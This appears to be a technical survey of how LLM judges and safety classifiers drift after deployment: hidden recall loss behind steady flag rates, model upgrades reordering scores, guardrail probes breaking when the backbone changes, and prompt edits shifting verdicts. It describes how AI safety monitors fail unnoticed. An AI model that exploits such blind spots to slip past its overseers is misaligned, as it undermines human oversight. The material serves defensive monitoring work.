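# Detecting gradual drift in LLM-based classifiers and judges after deployment

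## What judges and safety classifiers measure, and what it means for them to drift

AI systems run at scale produce far more output than people can read, so organisations use language models to check it. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, rank or approve outputs against written criteria, such as whether an answer is correct or how polite a chatbot's reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. A safety classifier is a model that labels content or behaviour as allowed or violating, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Either one becomes an overseer once people rely on its verdicts to control or evaluate another system.

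Judge drift is a change over time in how an overseer's verdicts relate to the standard its operators intended, whatever the cause. System drift is a change in the quality or behaviour of the system being judged. People easily confuse the two because both change the same scores. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge scores each interaction, a dashboard tracks the rolling average, and engineers get an alert when the average falls. This arrangement treats the judge as fixed, so a lower score can only mean a worse product.

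### From input to decision

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a developer guide to the company's free moderation service, describes a typical safety classifier. An application sends in text or an image, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories of harm. In the guide's example, one frame of a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags only violence. The application can then block the image, queue it for human review or do nothing.

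An LLM judge works the same way but also has a prompt or rubric that states the criteria. The model receives the input and prompt and produces a score, which is compared with a threshold to reach a decision. A change to any of these parts can change the decision, and operators do not control all of them. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time". Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, study the case where a pipeline keeps its prompts and threshold and only the model's weights change. They treat each version of a judge as a separate measurement function, a rule that takes an object and returns a score.

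Judges that give scores also differ in severity, the tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay scoring, found offsets of 23 to 189 points from human scores on a 1,000-point scale, depending on the judge. An offset that is the same for every essay doesn't change the ranking, but it can change which essays pass a fixed mark. If a judge becomes 50 points harsher, it will fail every essay that used to clear the mark by less than 50 points.

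### Error rates, and why a steady flag rate proves little

Checking a judge means comparing its verdicts with ground truth, the label that the intended standard would assign. Expert human labels usually stand in for ground truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the human label and the judge's verdict as two functions of the same item, each equal to 0 or 1. We use 1 to mean "violating" and define four quantities from these labels and verdicts.

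- Recall is the share of truly violating items that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all items that truly violate.
- Agreement with humans is the share of all items on which the verdict matches the human label.

The share of items that a classifier flags depends on the first three. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the formula:

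flag rate = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Take a platform where 2% of items violate the rules, and a classifier with recall 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.010. The flag rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.010 × 0.98, or 2.78%. Now let recall fall to 0.70 while the false-positive rate creeps up to 0.0141. For every 100,000 items the figures are these:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
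| Violations caught | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 600 |
| Acceptable items wrongly flagged | 980 | 1,382 |
| Flag rate | 2.78% | 2.78% |
| Agreement with human labels | 98.8% | 98.0% |

Misses have tripled, but a chart of the flag rate would be flat. Because there are 49 acceptable items for every violating one, a rise of only 0.41 percentage points in the false-positive rate adds as many flags as a 20-point fall in recall removes. The rarer the violations, the smaller the false-positive rise needed to hide a given loss of recall.

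Agreement with humans hardly helps detect the change in this example, because it drops by less than a percentage point, to a level that a classifier could match by never flagging anything. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of acceptable items that the classifier lets through, which falls from 0.945 to 0.843. They also warn about Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Kappa falls from about 0.75 to 0.58 in the example, but it also moves when only the base rate changes, so a lower kappa need not mean a worse judge.

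Which of two judges looks better can depend on the measure. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 items, 8.3% of them violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and the second 57%, but the second had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because it raised fewer false alarms. They call the first judge better, which is right for their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. A platform that pays a reviewer for every false alarm might reasonably prefer the second.

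The base rate can hide a change as well. Keep the false-positive rate at 0.010, let recall fall to 0.70, and let violations rise from 2% to 2.58% of traffic: the flag rate is again 2.78%. An operator can try to work backwards from flags to violations, with a correction that Lee and colleagues adopt from epidemiology:

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

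But the formula needs current error rates. Anyone who entered the launch values of 0.90 and 0.010 would get a base rate of 2.0% and conclude that nothing had changed. People often skip the correction altogether and treat raw judge outputs as direct measurements of quality, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

### Three places where drift can enter

Write the overseer as a function f, where f(x) is 1 if it flags input x and 0 if it does not. (If verdicts vary from run to run, f(x) is the probability of a flag.) Inputs arrive with probabilities P(x). The intended standard gives each input its correct label with probability P(y|x), which can lie between 0 and 1 because some items are ambiguous without more context. Recall is then

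recall = Σ f(x) P(y=1|x) P(x) / Σ P(y=1|x) P(x)

with the sums running over all possible inputs. The right-hand side contains the judge f, the input mix P(x) and the standard P(y|x), and nothing else. The false-positive rate has the same form, with P(y=0|x) in place of P(y=1|x). So any drift in these error rates has to come in through at least one of the three.

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on data streams, where the usual reference is Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues (2014). *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* formally defines drift as a change between two times in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The definition doesn't include the function f, presumably because someone who trained their own model knew when they had changed it. Someone using a judge hosted by another company may not know when it has changed.

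**A change in f** means that identical inputs get different verdicts, for example because of a new model version, an edited prompt or a moved threshold. Li calls this judge drift. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy because the stream of cases has changed. Both fit the broad definition above but call for different repairs, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

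Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while the correct label for each input stays the same. It can make a judge perform much worse even when the model and the rules haven't changed. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violations in English and 50% in another language. If English accounts for 90% of violations, overall recall is 90.5%. If the English share falls to 50%, recall falls to 72.5%.

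Changing the system being judged can also have this effect. Fiedler had one judge, Mistral Large, mark biology answers from two models, and measured its quality as recall minus the false-positive rate, with "correct" as the positive class. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is hard to tell from chance. The gap was smaller on mathematics, where the data were compatible with no gap. A judge's error rates measured on one product's outputs may therefore not apply to the outputs of that product's successor.

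Concept drift, in the strict sense, is **a change in P(y|x)**, meaning that the correct label for a given input changes. Much of the literature also uses the term for drift in general, so Gama and colleagues call the strict sense "real concept drift" and a change in P(x) "virtual drift". They give the example of someone who follows property news to find a flat. Once the person has bought one and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become relevant and articles about dwellings stop being relevant, although the articles themselves are the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which certain patchy patterns on a chest X-ray that would have been labelled "bacterial pneumonia" before 2020 might afterwards be labelled "COVID-19 pneumonia". The equivalent for a platform is a policy change that bans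 something previously allowed.

Concept drift alone does not change the flag rate, Σ f(x) P(x), because the formula does not depend on the standard. If the rules change, a third of all verdicts can become wrong while every score stays the same. Charts of inputs and outputs will not show this, so someone has to compare verdicts with labels made under the new rules.

Label shift fits the scheme less neatly. It is a change in how common each class is, while the mix of items within each class stays the same, as when a campaign triples the volume of a familiar kind of spam. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but the flag rate rises because a larger share of items is spam. For clear-cut items, this is only a change in P(x). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that for ambiguous items, the standard's answer changes too. Suppose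 a short coded message makes up 10% of violating posts and 0.5% of acceptable ones. When 2% of posts violate, Bayes' theorem gives such a message a 29% chance of being a violation. When 10% violate, the chance is 69%. A classifier that was right to let the message through before the increase would now be wrong more often than not, although the message and the rules are unchanged.

These changes often happen together. For example, a spam campaign brings new wording and greater volume, and the platform may respond with a new rule and an edited prompt in the same week.

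### How drift unfolds over time

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Gama and colleagues distinguish four patterns and illustrate the first two with a sensor in a chemical plant. In sudden drift, someone replaces the sensor with one that has a different calibration. In incremental drift, the sensor wears out, passing through many intermediate states. In gradual drift, the old and new states alternate for a while before the new one takes over, as when a reader's interests change but the reader still returns to old topics for a time. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as happens in fashion. A single odd reading is an outlier and does not count as drift.

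For an LLM judge, an overnight model swap causes sudden drift, and slang that changes a little every month causes incremental drift. A provider that sends 5% of requests to a new version, then 20%, then all of them, causes gradual drift in the survey's sense. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sudden drift from the other two by its width, the distance between where a drift begins and where it is complete. Sudden drift has zero width, while gradual and incremental drift have positive width. Both slow kinds are gradual in ordinary English, and they raise the same difficulty.

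Gradual drift is hard to detect because each step is smaller than the noise. Suppose reviewers label 200 truly violating items a week, and recall falls from 0.90 to 0.70 over 40 weeks, half a percentage point at a time. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two neighbouring weeks by about 3 points, so a week-on-week comparison is very unlikely to show the decline. If recall had fallen by the same 20 points all at once, the drop would have been about five standard errors and hard to miss. Comparing each week with launch week works better eventually, but after ten weeks the gap is only 5 points, or about one and a half standard errors, even though the classifier already misses 50% more violations than it did at launch. Gama and colleagues warn of a related problem with models that learn from a sliding window of recent data, which may fail when a slow change lasts longer than the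 window.

Experiments mostly support this. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten drift detectors on 16 streams of tabular data. Most of the streams with gradual drift were among those on which the detectors did worst. *When to Retrain* (2026) tested ADWIN, a common detector that compares average error in older and newer stretches of recent data. With an unchanged model, the closest match to a deployed judge, errors climbed visibly under gradual drift, yet ADWIN triggered only 30% of the retraining that the budget allowed because the rise was too slow to produce the sharp contrast its test needs.

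In an image-classification experiment in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), by contrast, detection time rose only from 15 for a sudden shift to 19 for a slow ramp, and the paper treats gradual drift mainly as a matter of pacing the checks that follow an alarm. How much slow drift delays detection probably depends on how steep the ramp is relative to the noise, and a slow ramp in a short experiment may be steep compared with a year of changing slang. None of these three experiments used an LLM judge, so they support the general pattern better than any particular figure.

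### Three questions to keep apart

According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), surveys of drift research usually cover three questions: whether drift has occurred, what has changed and how to respond. A change in verdicts may be an improvement, so before responding, an overseer has to answer the first two questions and also determine whether the verdicts got better or worse.

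1. **Did anything change?** Scores, flag rates and repeated queries can sometimes settle this without human labels. Where labels do arrive, sequential tests let an operator check after each one.
2. **Which part changed?** It may be the judge, the inputs, the standard or the system under judgment. Anchor sets, fixed items with frozen human labels, help to separate a changed judge from a changed system.
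3. **Did accuracy fall?** *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) lists gold labels, meaning trusted human ones, as the requirement for learning where a judge errs and in which direction.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a model upgrade can change thousands of verdicts, mostly for the better. A new content policy can make a classifier worse without changing any of its inputs or verdicts.

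## Updates to the underlying model

When a provider releases a new version of a model, a team using the old version as a judge can often switch by changing one line of configuration. The prompt, the threshold and the incoming items stay the same. In the notation of the previous section, f changes while P(x) and P(y|x) do not. The effect can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one upgrade within a model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

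Newer judges are not consistently harsher or better than the ones they replace, though both expectations are common. Zhang and Yang describe the expectation of harsher judges as a planning assumption among people who run automated pipelines. Expecting a newer judge to be better implies that nobody needs to check the prompt again.

### Three ways a new version can change the scores

Zhang and Yang write the score that a judge gives to item x as

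s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score on the judge's scale. Nobody can observe these parts directly, but a change in each one affects the scores in a different way.

A change in b is a change in severity. It shifts every score by the same amount, which keeps the items in order but moves some of them across a fixed pass mark. The team can correct this by calibration, such as raising the pass mark by one if every score rises by one point. More generally, it can fit a conversion from old scores to new ones on items that both versions have scored.

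An update that changes the relative weights a judge gives its criteria can change how it ranks items. Suppose the old judge weighted soundness and novelty equally, and the new one weights them 80 to 20. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty used to score 6, as did one with 5 and 7. They now score 7.2 and 5.4. No formula can convert an old score of 6 into both 7.2 and 5.4, so the team has to rescore its old items with the new judge or keep the old judge. Zhang and Yang prove that if the old and new weights are not proportional and the items are varied enough, some pairs of items must swap places in the ranking.

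The third failure is a loss of resolution, which happens when g becomes nearly flat over the range that matters. The judge then gives almost every item the same score, though its written comments may still differ. Calibration can't fix this, so the team should not deploy the judge with that prompt.

### Three upgrades with everything else frozen

To see which of these failures occur in practice, Zhang and Yang compared adjacent versions of three open-weight models, whose exact files they could keep unchanged. The models scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had rated. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors, including 12 clean ones and 12 with known flaws, and the other 300 formed the pool. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study in six stages, locking the prompts, code and analysis for each stage before collecting any verdicts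 in it.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift on the pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Order agreement, old version with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Order agreement, each version with itself | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.70 and 0.82 | 0.34 and 0.76 |
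| Top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Shifts and gaps are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Order agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The last row gives the share of selected proposals that changed when a pipeline picked the top 30%.

Qwen's update mainly moved the zero point of its scoring scale. Scores shifted by almost the same amount on the anchors (0.31 SD) as on the pool, and the new version separated good proposals from bad ones more clearly.

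Gemma's average shift was small, with a confidence interval that includes zero, but the new version ranked the proposals differently. It was 0.80 SD stricter on the third that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. A dashboard that tracks only the mean would show almost no change.

After its upgrade, Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, so it could no longer distinguish between most items. The 59% change in its selection needs careful interpretation because, with so many ties, the tie-breaking rule decides most of the selection, and choosing at random would replace about 70% of it. The old Mistral was also noisy, replacing 38% of its selection when it scored the pool a second time. These percentages are rough, since an appendix to the paper gives a range of 34% to 52% for the three upgrades instead of 37% to 59%. The order agreement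 in the table is firmer evidence because, for every upgrade, the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself.

The collapse was limited to the scores the new Mistral gave proposals. It still wrote comments tailored to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones, which the old version had not done. Changing the sampling temperature made no real difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, raising it from 0.31 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.94 for the old version. The same upgrade caused no collapse on 48 code-review items, although the new version was 0.79 SD more lenient there. Testing the new model only on code would therefore not have revealed the problem with proposals.

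### Why the old scores are hard to recover

A newer model might give different verdicts because it knows more. In that case, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores together. Zhang and Yang tested this by attaching to each proposal a packet of neutral facts that a model from a third family had extracted from the proposal's text. They compared these packets with placebos that contained only general statements about the research area.

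Across 128 proposals scored by the Qwen and Gemma pairs, adding a packet of real facts to the prompt narrowed the gap between versions by 0.06 SD (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Placebo packets narrowed it more, by 0.17 SD for Qwen and 0.11 SD for Gemma, though only the Qwen result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Having a packet in the prompt seems to matter more than what it contains.

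The test is limited because the facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had identified. Short lists of defects covered 29%. These lists seemed to help in an exploratory analysis, but the benefit did not replicate in a preregistered test on Mistral. Nobody has yet tried evidence prepared by experts.

Calibration did little better. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones on 24 anchors, and required in advance that it remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. Instead, it widened the gap in both model families, by 15% for Qwen and from 0.06 to 0.74 SD for Gemma. The Gemma increase was partly because the old version had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, which left too little variation to estimate a slope.

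Fitting the line on 80 randomly chosen pool proposals instead removed 81% of Qwen's average gap in a typical draw, but for Gemma it still missed the target in 77% of draws. Even a line fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores had moved. For Qwen, much of that variation is run-to-run noise, which no conversion could remove. For Gemma, most of it is stable, so the same proposals' scores move each time. Calibration can therefore correct an average or a pass rate while leaving many individual verdicts changed.

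### An audit before the switch

Since the three failures need different remedies, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on anchors from the judge's own domain, before the new version scores anything that matters. It asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the new scores fall on one value, or do clean and flawed anchors lie less than 0.30 SD apart? If so, do not deploy the new judge.
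2. Do the two versions agree on the order less than each agrees with itself? If so, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree about pass or fail on more than 10% of anchors? If so, calibrate.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of the data from the three upgrades, so later model pairs are a better test. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 and 12.5% of pass-or-fail decisions changed, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 pool proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD and 33% of decisions changed, which calibration reduced to 19%. The audit identified the right kind of problem but underestimated its size. For DeepSeek's V4 Flash and the more capable V4 Pro, it found a shift of 0.42 SD towards leniency and again recommended calibration, but Zhang and Yang did not check that pair on the pool. Both pairs ran through providers'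 APIs, where even a dated version can change without notice.

The second question is the least useful of the three. The thresholds fixed in advance for the GPT test covered only the first and third questions, but the upgrade would have failed the second too. Order agreement between the two versions was 0.85 on the anchors, below the 0.89 and 0.92 measured when each version was compared with itself. Qwen also fails the second question, even though it is the clearest case of a moved origin. A question that most upgrades fail is not much use for sorting them, so a team would have to decide in advance how much reordering it can tolerate.

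The first question works better when both parts are used. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, the separation test detected the collapsed Mistral only 51% of the time, but the pile-up of scores on one value was unmistakable. For healthy judges, about 24 anchors were enough to reach the same diagnosis as the full 48, provided the sample included both clean and flawed items.

### Are newer judges stricter or better?

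Among the five pairs, GPT became stricter and Gemma may have too, while Qwen and Mistral became more lenient. DeepSeek's larger model was also more lenient than its smaller one. Five pairs are too few to show which direction is more common, but they do show that newer models are not always stricter. The direction of a change also doesn't show whether the model became a better judge. The old Qwen scored clean proposals too low, so its successor's leniency was partly a correction.

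*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) has the broadest comparison of quality across model versions. It tested 23 versions from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families, using two fixed prompts, on search results that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 for relevance. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model gives a grade directly, while with EXAM it rates how well a passage answers each of a set of questions, and the grade is calculated from those ratings. The table shows, for selected upgrades, how often the model's grade exactly matched the human one on the 2019 data.

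| Upgrade | UMBRELA | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Qwen 3 8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B → Qwen 3.5 9B | 42.8% → 36.1% | 15.2% → 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 52.1% → 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |

The same upgrade can help under one prompt and hurt under the other, as happened with GPT-5 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini, released between the two GPT models in the table, scored 45.8% with UMBRELA, so the decline began before GPT-5. With GPT-5 Mini, correlation with the human grades fell from 0.61 to 0.56, a much smaller drop than in exact matches. This suggests a good part of the loss came from where the new model set the boundaries between grades. Calibration might correct that, but Yu and colleagues did not test it.

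They also counted regressions, items that the old version graded exactly right and the new one got wrong. The move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini had a regression rate of 28.0% under UMBRELA. The paper describes this as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but it fits the other results only if it is a share of all items. Exact matches fell by more than 20 percentage points in both years' data, and losing 28% of the correct judgements would account for at most 17 points. On that reading, the new model got wrong about half of the items that the old one had graded correctly.

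The rate was 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but only 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was clearly more accurate than 3.1 under UMBRELA, yet it newly misjudged 5.7% of items. Sampling noise probably explains little of this for Gemini, because its exact-match rate varied by less than 0.1 points over three repeated runs. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the GPT runs.

To find out why verdicts got worse, they used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions on regressed items. Under UMBRELA, the most common fault, at 31%, was focusing too narrowly on one keyword or detail. Under EXAM, a third of regressions came from grading marginally relevant passages as completely irrelevant. In another 18%, the reasoning was sound but the final grade contradicted it, which resembles what happened to Mistral. These shares are tentative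 because Gemini 3.8 Flash was itself one of the models under study and humans checked only 50 cases.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found few reliable gains from upgrading a judge's model. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 on three datasets where people had chosen the better of two answers, comparing each model with the next larger or newer one, for 18 comparisons in total. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant gains came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) with the next size up (4 billion), on two of the three datasets. On one of them, LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons was significant even before correction, and none showed a difference of more than 2.2 percentage points.

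The two judges can disagree on many items and still produce a null result of this kind, because the test compares the number of items that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new one got right. If both numbers are 100, the test finds no difference, even though 200 verdicts have changed.

Stronger judges in the same study were still biased, but less so. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts and the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7%.

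Some upgrades improve the judge. In Zhang and Yang's study, the new Gemma matched reviewers' soundness ratings better than any of the other five open-weight judges, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35. It also reordered proposals most clearly. A team that stayed with the old Gemma to keep scores stable would have had a worse judge.

### Classifiers that read another model's internals

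Some safety classifiers take as input the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes text, rather than the text itself. Researchers usually call these numbers an embedding when they use them to represent a whole text, and a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states is called a probe. A probe adds little computation because the language model has already done most of it. But if someone replaces that model, the probe receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on, even though its own weights and threshold haven't changed.

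Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this situation. They trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings of 7,000 online comments, then added random noise of 0 to 0.15 per coordinate to the embeddings of test comments to stand in for a model update. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. With noise below 0.01, AUC fell by less than 5% from its starting level of 0.85 to 0.90. With noise of 0.028, AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

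Accuracy fell to 52%, about the level of guessing, but an operator watching average confidence would have seen only a modest dip, from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier's confidence was above 0.8 on 72% of its errors.

The relevance of this result to real updates depends on the size of the noise, which the paper describes misleadingly. Sahoo and colleagues equate noise of 0.02 with a turn of about 1° in the embedding, but they add that noise to each of the 896 coordinates of a vector of length 1. The noise vector therefore has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31°. This puts the sharp drop they found somewhere between 17° and 31°, not at 1° or 2°. They also report a collapse when they add one fixed vector to every embedding. That is hard to reconcile with their formulas, because the addition shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by almost the same amount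 and should leave AUC nearly unchanged.

Random noise also simulates a model update poorly, because it shifts each comment's score independently and so scrambles the comments' order, whereas an update applies the same new model to every comment. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates and list the size of drift in production as unknown.

Classifiers held up better in experiments with real successor models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. In the reasoning models, the internal representation of a typical prompt had rotated by roughly 16° to 38°, as much as under the noise that destroyed the toxicity classifier.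 Yet across all eight successors, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set. A linear probe responds only to movement along one direction, and part of the rotation was probably in other directions.

Updating the underlying model can make a classifier's threshold unsuitable even when the classifier ranks inputs almost as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model in 16 real updates, two of which they tested on a second dataset. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests. The largest increase was from 1.0% to 15.1%, when the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B replaced the base version. In one update, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, recall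 instead fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

This is close to a moved origin in Zhang and Yang's terms. The scores of harmless prompts shifted and their spread widened or narrowed, but harmful prompts still mostly scored higher than harmless ones. Updates meant to make a model safer may disturb its probes most. After Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned the base Mistral on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer reached 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general instruction training.

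Model updates can also disrupt ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision left most probes intact, but fine-tuning often degraded them, by amounts that varied sharply between probes. Usually the model still represented the relevant information, but the old probe no longer lined up with it.

When the ranking does survive, the threshold is easy to fix. Shire and Kim took the harmless prompts that had set the original threshold, scored them again using the new model and recomputed the threshold. In the nine tests where they tried this, the false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target without any new labels. Recall may not recover, however. In the worst case above, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the fix. Detecting that loss requires labelled harmful prompts.

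## Edits to the prompt and rubric

Operators control a judge's prompt, and editing it changes f just as switching to a new model does. They might tidy the wording, add an example, or ask for JSON (a machine-readable text format) instead of plain text. Some edits are meant to change verdicts, as when Li simulated judge drift by giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt, but many are meant only as routine maintenance.

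An edit can have three effects that need different repairs. It can make the judge's answers unparseable, so the software that reads them can't extract a verdict. It can make the judgments worse. Or it can shift the scale, so that the judge gives a different number for the same opinion of an item. All three can show up on a dashboard as a lower average score.

### Unparseable output

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the answer as JSON. They used one base prompt and three paraphrases with identical requirements. With one paraphrase, the share of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers that contained valid JSON fell from 98.6% to 31.2%. One answer was invalid only because it gave a list of three terms without brackets. When Maiti and Chowdhury extracted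 the category from the broken text, 94% of the labels matched those from the base prompt. Repeating the base prompt three times left 97.7% of labels the same, so the paraphrase had barely changed how the model classified the items.

Five of the eight models kept producing valid JSON at least 84% of the time under every paraphrase, so the problem depends on the model. The damage also depends on how the pipeline handles unreadable answers. If it scores them as 0, the average falls sharply and people notice. If it treats them as "allowed", a safety classifier with a recall of 0.90 and only 31% readable answers drops to a recall of about 0.28, assuming its answers on violating items are readable as often as the rest. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that when judges debate each other, nobody can attribute a shift in verdicts to the debate itself without logs of parsing failures and fallbacks.

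### The workshop study of prompt-level drift

Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, from the 2026 ICLR workshop *Catch, Adapt, and Operate*, studied edits to the prompts of both judges and the models they judge. The edits changed wording, order, markers, delimiters or emphasis but kept the task the same. Zhu saved the models' outputs once and derived all later scores and tables from that snapshot, so if two judge prompts give an output different scores, a change in the output can't be the reason.

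One part of the study edited the prompts given to the models being judged, whose answers had to contain three sections. Three models each scored the outputs of the other two, giving 48 verdicts per condition. When the prompt stated the required format explicitly, the judges reported format violations in 8 of 48 verdicts. When the prompt only implied the format, they reported violations in 34, and the mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. Failures rose on all five rubric criteria. The edits didn't form a scale from mild to severe, and some variants preserved the format better than the baseline did.

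The other part changed the judge's prompt. ChatGPT scored the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three versions:

| Judge prompt | Outputs with broken format | Mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

This result weakens the earlier one. If the baseline judge was v0, as the numbering suggests, 8 of the 34 broken formats disappear under either later prompt. The samples are also tiny. Two judges scored each model's outputs, so the 48 verdicts probably cover only 24 outputs. The scores can't show which judge prompt was right. However, a few lines of code can check whether an answer has three sections, so there is little reason to use an LLM for this. Zhu recommends pinning the versions of all prompts and judges and never pooling scores from different judge versions.

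### Worse judgments or a shifted scale

When the answers are readable, checking whether the items keep their order helps to distinguish a shifted scale from worse judgment. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that changing the score format moved the level of the ratings but left their ranking largely intact. This is mostly a shifted scale, which a new threshold can correct. A new threshold can't restore lost AUC, however. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations, reports that a change in prompt or response format moved AUC by about 0.04 for OpenAI's o3 and materially degraded GPT-5 and Gemini.

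Changing the numbers on a rating scale can change the verdicts. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales, which differed in range and in whether they included fractions or negative numbers. After conversion to a common range of 0 to 1, changing one of these features moved scores by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about 20% of texts between "low", "middle" and "high", and 29% to 40% in the toxicity task. When the scale included negative numbers, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", which pushed more texts into the high category. Detailed rubrics made almost no difference.

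Rounding would cause some of that 20% even if the judge were perfectly consistent. A text rated 0.30 on a continuous scale counts as low, but on a three-point scale it rounds to the middle. Rounding can't be the main cause, because allowing or forbidding fractions changed the category of about as many texts on 21-point scales, where rounding shifts ratings less, as on three-point ones.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that rewording judge prompts moved roughly 30% of scores by one point. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), switching to JSON output with the reasoning before the verdict left 275 of 299 verdicts unchanged, and the other 24 changed in no consistent direction.

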